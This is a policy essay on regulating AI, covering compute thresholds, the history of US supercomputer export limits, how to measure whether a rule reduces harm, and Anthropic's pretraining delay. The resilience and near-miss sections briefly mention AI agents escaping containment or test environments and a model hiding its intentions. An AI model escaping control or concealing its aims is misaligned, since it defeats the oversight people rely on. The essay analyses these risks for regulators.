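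Resilience avoids the trouble with markers because it doesn't require anyone to define which models are dangerous. A hospital that installs security updates within a day is safer from every attacker, whether the attacker uses a frontier model, a distilled copy or no AI at all.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts on hospitals each year and 100 succeed. In 40% of the attempts, they use models from companies that a law covers. If the law made those models useless for attacks, and half of the attackers who relied on them switched to equally effective tools while the rest gave up, 800 attempts would remain and 80 would succeed. If hospitals instead improved their defences enough to halve the success rate, 50 would succeed. Doing both would reduce the number to 40.

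In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also argued for resilience over keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argued that such limits are hard to enforce and that relying on a few companies for everyone's safety creates single points of failure. The containment failures of 2026 support the second point, since the agents that escaped belonged to some of the organisations with the most safety staff.

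Improving security at thousands of hospitals, water companies and banks costs far more than writing rules for a handful of developers. The hospitals that most need better security usually can't afford it. Government money could help, and so could each industry's regulator. Howell's argument for regulating the sectors that use AI fits best here. A bank regulator can require faster software updates without deciding who might attack the bank.

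Resilience also works better against many small harms than against a single catastrophe. After a cyberattack, a hospital's staff can restore the records from a backup and learn from the mistake. A single engineered virus that spreads around the world could be catastrophic, although stockpiles of masks and faster vaccine production would still reduce the number of deaths. It is harder to say what would make a society resilient to an AI system that had escaped human control and was more capable than the people trying to stop it.

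The disagreement is largely about how much time organisations have. If they adopt AI as gradually as Kapoor and his colleagues expect, they will have years to strengthen their defences. Some of the people Hashim and colleagues describe think AI could be training its own successors by the summer of 2027, and few hospitals could replace their computer systems by then.

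## Revising a rule and measuring whether it works

Even a good threshold has to change as the technology does, and somebody has to check that the rule is reducing harm. The United States spent more than twenty years trying to keep a threshold for powerful computers up to date, in order to stop countries such as the Soviet Union, and later China and Russia, from using American machines to design weapons.

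### Export limits on powerful computers, 1984–2006

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. From 1991 the US Commerce Department used a score, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide which computers needed an export licence.

To calculate it, an exporter took the fastest rate at which each processor could work and adjusted it for the length of the numbers, so that 32-bit operations counted for two-thirds as much as 64-bit ones. If several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%. A computer with eight processors of 4,000 MTOPS each therefore scored

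4,000 × (1 + 7 × 0.75) = 25,000 MTOPS

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the limits. From 1996 the limits varied by country, and the later rows of this table give the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India.

| Date announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
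| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers had lower limits until August 2000, starting at 2,000 in 1996.

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling every year. Officials raised it to follow the market. In August 2000 they expected computers scoring 26,000 to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The January 2002 limit matched the score of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. Even so, the limits went out of date quickly. Most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000, so many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

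Exporters also had to notify the government before selling computers above a second limit. In 1997 Congress passed a law that slowed changes to this limit by requiring the President to justify each increase and then wait six months. An increase to 12,500 took effect on 14 August 2000. Sixteen days later the President announced another, to 28,000, which could not take effect until February 2001.

### What the auditors found

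Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), called the whole system ineffective. In *Export Controls* (2000), the GAO pointed out that the limits applied to single machines, but anyone could link many small ones into a cluster. By May 1999, people had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set the following year. The limits may still have blocked a few uses, because clusters were harder to run than to build and some military problems cannot be split among many machines.

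The score was also a poor measure of performance. It depended mainly on the processor's speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other parts. A group of experts had found in 1997 that a computer's real performance could differ from its score by a factor of two. They recommended re-examining any such measure every two years.

The auditors' third criticism concerned the reasons given for each increase. The law required the President to consider every military use that a higher limit would allow. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report of August 2000 discussed only 22 and did not assess how any of them would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also found the next increase inadequately justified, and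 GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the case for a limit of 190,000 MTOPS focused on how easily other countries could get such computers.

This seems the most serious of the three, because officials had largely stopped asking what was dangerous and were asking what they could control instead. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a supercomputer that scored 958. The 2002 limit was almost 200 times as high. Officials could reasonably answer that banning such widely sold computers would not have stopped anyone from getting them. But in that case the rule no longer did anything about fighter design, and raising the limit hid this.

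A 1995 study for the same two departments had called MTOPS a poor measure. Ten years later the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a replacement called adjusted peak performance, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. The new measure counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the rate by 0.9 for the vector processors common in specialised supercomputers and by 0.3 for ordinary processors. The limit is therefore three times as strict for vector machines, which a buyer can't easily assemble from standard parts. Critics replied that the change merely replaced one measure of speed with another.

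### Four ways to keep a threshold current

The computer limits became outdated mainly because ordinary machines got faster, but compute thresholds for AI become outdated in two ways at once. As developers spend more, a fixed threshold covers more companies that are nowhere near the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a prominent critic of AI regulation, made this complaint in October 2026 about the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, saying it would eventually reach far smaller start-ups. More efficient training also lets more dangerous models fall below the same threshold, and raising the threshold would make that problem worse.

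Lawmakers have four main ways to update a threshold, and they differ most in what happens when nobody acts:

| Method | If nobody acts | Where AI law uses it |
|---|---|---|
| An agency may change the figure | The old figure stays | EU AI Act; proposed in the FRONTIER Act, upwards only |
| An agency must review the figure by a set date | The legislature can ignore the review | California's SB 53, every year |
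| The line moves with the best models | It keeps moving | The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities |
| The rule expires | The rule ends | Neither the EU's nor California's threshold |

By December 2026 none of these methods had changed a compute threshold. California's first review was due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature make changes. President Biden's 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to keep the order's thresholds up to date, but President Trump revoked the order before the department had changed them. Agencies can move faster when they want to, as the repeated changes to the AI chip limits show.

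A threshold that moves with the technology saves officials from guessing what companies will sell next year. In 2000 some experts suggested requiring licences only for computers fast enough for the Top 500, a public list of the world's fastest machines updated twice a year. A government official objected to a similar idea, an index based on sales, because it was unrelated to national security. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same weakness, since it isn't tied to any level of danger.

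An expiry date forces the legislature to look at the evidence again, but a useful rule can lapse because Congress is busy or divided. An expiry date may suit a provision that lawmakers regard as temporary. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would have frozen state laws about AI development for a limited time.

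Agency revision with a required review probably works best, provided that the agency can move the threshold both up and down. A legislature could also change the default, for example by having the threshold halve each year unless the agency publishes reasons for keeping it. After three years without a decision, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 1.25 × 10^25. The rule would then cover more harmless models, and their developers would press the agency to decide. Under a fixed threshold, hardly anybody has a reason to complain about the dangerous models that the rule misses.

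Sometimes the measure itself has to be replaced, not just the number. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for this, and the ten years between the 1995 study and the new formula support their advice. A replacement needs the same scrutiny as the original. Pretraining loss is one candidate, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could game it. They note that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably be worse at predicting ordinary text, so it would seem weaker than it was.

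### Why compliance is the wrong test

Regulators can easily count how many companies filed a safety plan or passed an audit. Those figures show whether companies obey the rule, but not whether the target harm has fallen. If a weapons laboratory in 2000 had linked a hundred small computers that needed no licence, it would have had its supercomputer even if every exporter had obeyed the law. Intratec likewise obeyed the assault weapons ban when it sold the AB-10.

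Compliance still matters when interpreting a rule's failure. If attacks continue and half the developers have ignored the rule, the government should enforce it before concluding that it is badly designed. Better enforcement will not help if attacks continue even though everyone complies.

To measure whether a rule works, researchers need to compare the harm that happened with the harm that would have happened without the rule. If AI-assisted cyberattacks rise from 200 to 300 a year after a law passes, the law may still have worked, because more people may be using AI and there might have been 350 attacks without the law. Researchers can't observe that second number, so they have to estimate it from earlier trends or from similar places without the law. Both methods are difficult here, because earlier trends are a poor guide when the technology changes every few months, and a national law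 leaves few similar places for comparison.

### Why rare harms are hard to measure

Even with a perfectly stable trend, chance makes small numbers jump about. Suppose that a country has 50 serious incidents in the decade before a law and 40 in the decade after. That looks like a 20% improvement. If incidents happen independently of one another, the standard deviation of each count, the usual measure of how far it strays from its average by chance, is roughly its square root. For the difference between the two counts, it is

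√(50 + 40) ≈ 9.5

The fall of 10 is just over one standard deviation. If the law had no effect, chance would produce a fall at least that large about one time in six.

The reverse mistake is more likely. If the law does reduce incidents by 20%, from an average of 50 per decade to 40, a study using the common 5% standard of significance would detect the improvement less than one time in five. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need about 350 incidents from before the law. At five incidents a year, that means 70 years of data from before the law and another 70 from after it.

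These calculations are optimistic, because incidents often aren't independent. One attacker may copy another, or a single flaw in popular software may lead to a dozen break-ins in a month. If this doubles the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the 9.5 becomes 13.4. RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) explains that mass shootings are so rare, and vary so much from year to year, that researchers struggle to detect even fairly strong effects of gun laws. When a study finds no significant effect, the study was usually too weak to tell whether there was one. Where good studies don't exist, RAND thinks lawmakers must rely on logic and weaker evidence, for example by asking whether a limit on magazines could plausibly reduce the number of people a shooter hits.

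There may be no AI catastrophes to count. If a law halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one rises from 82% to 90%, so ten such years would be almost as likely without the law as with it. Five years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence, since they would happen 5% of the time even if the risk were 45% a year. A government that waits for this kind of evidence will wait indefinitely, and a few years without a catastrophe don't prove that its law works.

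### Incidents, near misses and misclassified models

Regulators can instead measure events that can lead to the harm but happen more often. For AI, near misses are an obvious choice, such as agents that escape from a test environment without hurting anyone. If escapes fell from 200 a year to 160, the drop of 40 would be about twice the standard deviation of the difference, which is 19. The same 20% improvement that could not be detected among 50 incidents in a decade would begin to show after one year.

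A reporting law changes how many near misses people report. Suppose the true number of escapes falls from 200 to 160, while the share that developers report rises from 50% to 80%. Reports would increase from 100 to 128, and the law would seem to have made things worse. A regulator could check the reporting rate by giving outside evaluators access to developers' logs and seeing what share of the escapes they find the developers had already reported. It should also divide the number of escapes by the amount of activity, since a company that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more escapes even if each agent is safer.

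Near misses also have to resemble the disasters they are meant to predict. Incidents in which agents stray outside a badly configured test may be weak evidence about the risk from a model that hides its intentions. Developers could eliminate these incidents without reducing that risk.

Another measure is how often the rule classifies models wrongly. The regulator already has test results for the models above a compute threshold, so it can count the harmless ones. To find the dangerous models that the rule misses, it has to test some below the threshold. Suppose 500 models fall below it, and the regulator tests 50 at random and finds 2 dangerous ones. The best estimate is that the rule misses 20, but with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from 2 to about 69. Testing the models that score highest on cheap general benchmarks would find more dangerous models for the same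 money. The regulator could also test a small random sample of the rest to check for dangerous models with low scores.

Regulators can also watch for developers redesigning models to avoid a rule. If many developers report training compute just below the threshold and few report slightly more, those just below it are probably doing this, as Japan's carmakers did with weight. Regulators can check this without judging how dangerous a model is, but they need compute figures from developers below the threshold, who don't have to report anything under most current laws.

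### Anthropic's six-week training delay

The choice of measure matters as much for voluntary steps. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. A day later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

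Six weeks is 42 days, so on this estimate about 95% of the delay disappears. The forecasters assume that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the model will probably start training with better methods than it would have had in November, which makes up for much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. It also comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, and nobody will be able to check it against what would have happened if Anthropic had started on time.

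Amodei has also proposed a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying 14 days as an experiment, and he suggests that a law could start with 60 to 90. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to this idea:

| Measure | Length | Estimated effect |
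|---|---|---|
| One delay before pretraining | 42 days | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Wait after every new model | 14 days | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Wait after every new model | 60 days | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

The rows use different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable. But the contrast makes sense, because a waiting period applies to every new model and holds back the research itself, while postponing a single training run does neither. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

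Whether 2 to 3 days counts as a failure depends on what the delay was for. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main reasons were to give Anthropic time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. A better way to measure progress on those aims would be to hire skilled hackers to try to steal the weights before and after the delay, and to compare how often the old and new models misbehave in the same tests. The date when dangerous capabilities arrive measures neither aim. If the company used the six weeks well, the delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone those capabilities.

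However, Amodei also had a broader aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September. He argued for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. A gain of 2 to 3 days does almost nothing for that. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the delay's effect on Anthropic, but a measure can be a heavy burden on a company without making the public much safer.

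### Scoring a compute rule

A legislature can run the same kind of check on a draft law. An imaginary bill, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models trained with 10^26 operations or more to pay for independent tests and add safeguards against misuse before release. The bill is meant to reduce serious AI-assisted cyberattacks, of which there are 200 a year. This figure and those below are invented, but a drafter would have to estimate each of them.

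Coverage comes first. Ten models on the market could substantially help an attacker, and the bill covers eight of them, along with four harmless ones. That sounds like 80% coverage, but attackers prefer the two small models that they can download, and they use the covered models in only 60% of attacks. If the safeguards halve this use, and attackers who switch to something else do 30% less damage, the multiplication from the assault weapons case gives

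60% × 50% × 30% = 9%

In response, one developer stops its next training run just below the threshold, and another releases a distilled model that the bill doesn't cover. The covered models' share of attacks drops to 45%.

Two years later the threshold is still 10^26. Efficiency has tripled each year, as usual, so developers need only about a ninth of the compute to match the models that worried the legislature. Covered models are now used in only 20% of attacks, and attackers who switch to alternatives do just 10% less damage, because the alternatives are now nearly as good.

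| Stage | Covered models' share of attacks | Fall in their use | Harm avoided per switch | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drafted | 60% | 50% | 30% | 9% |
| After redesign | 45% | 50% | 30% | 6.8% |
| After two years without revision | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The regulator could show that the safeguards work, but not that they have reduced attacks. Even if the full 9% appeared as fewer attacks, there would be 182 in the first year instead of 200. That difference of 18 is smaller than its standard deviation of 19.5, so it could easily be due to chance. The safeguards themselves are much easier to evaluate. If testers try 200 attack tasks with a model before its developer adds safeguards and 200 afterwards, and their success rate falls from 60% to 30%, chance is not a plausible explanation.

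| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Fair | Catches most dangerous models, but fewer of the attacks |
| Redesign | Fair | Loses a quarter of its effect |
| Ageing | Poor | Loses most of the rest within two years |
| Measurable effect | Poor for attacks, good for safeguards | Too few attacks to separate the effect from chance |

These scores should be multiplied rather than added, because a rule that covers almost none of the harm achieves almost nothing, however well it does on the other tests.

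The agency can still use the scores to see where a repair would help most. Suppose it could lower the threshold every year, and this kept the covered models' share at 45% and the harm avoided per switch at 20%. The reduction after two years would be 4.5% instead of 1%, or about seven more attacks prevented each year. The lower threshold might also cover 16 more harmless models. If each test costs $500,000, that would add $8 million a year, or a little over $1 million for each additional attack prevented. An attack that shuts down a large hospital for a week can easily cost more than that.
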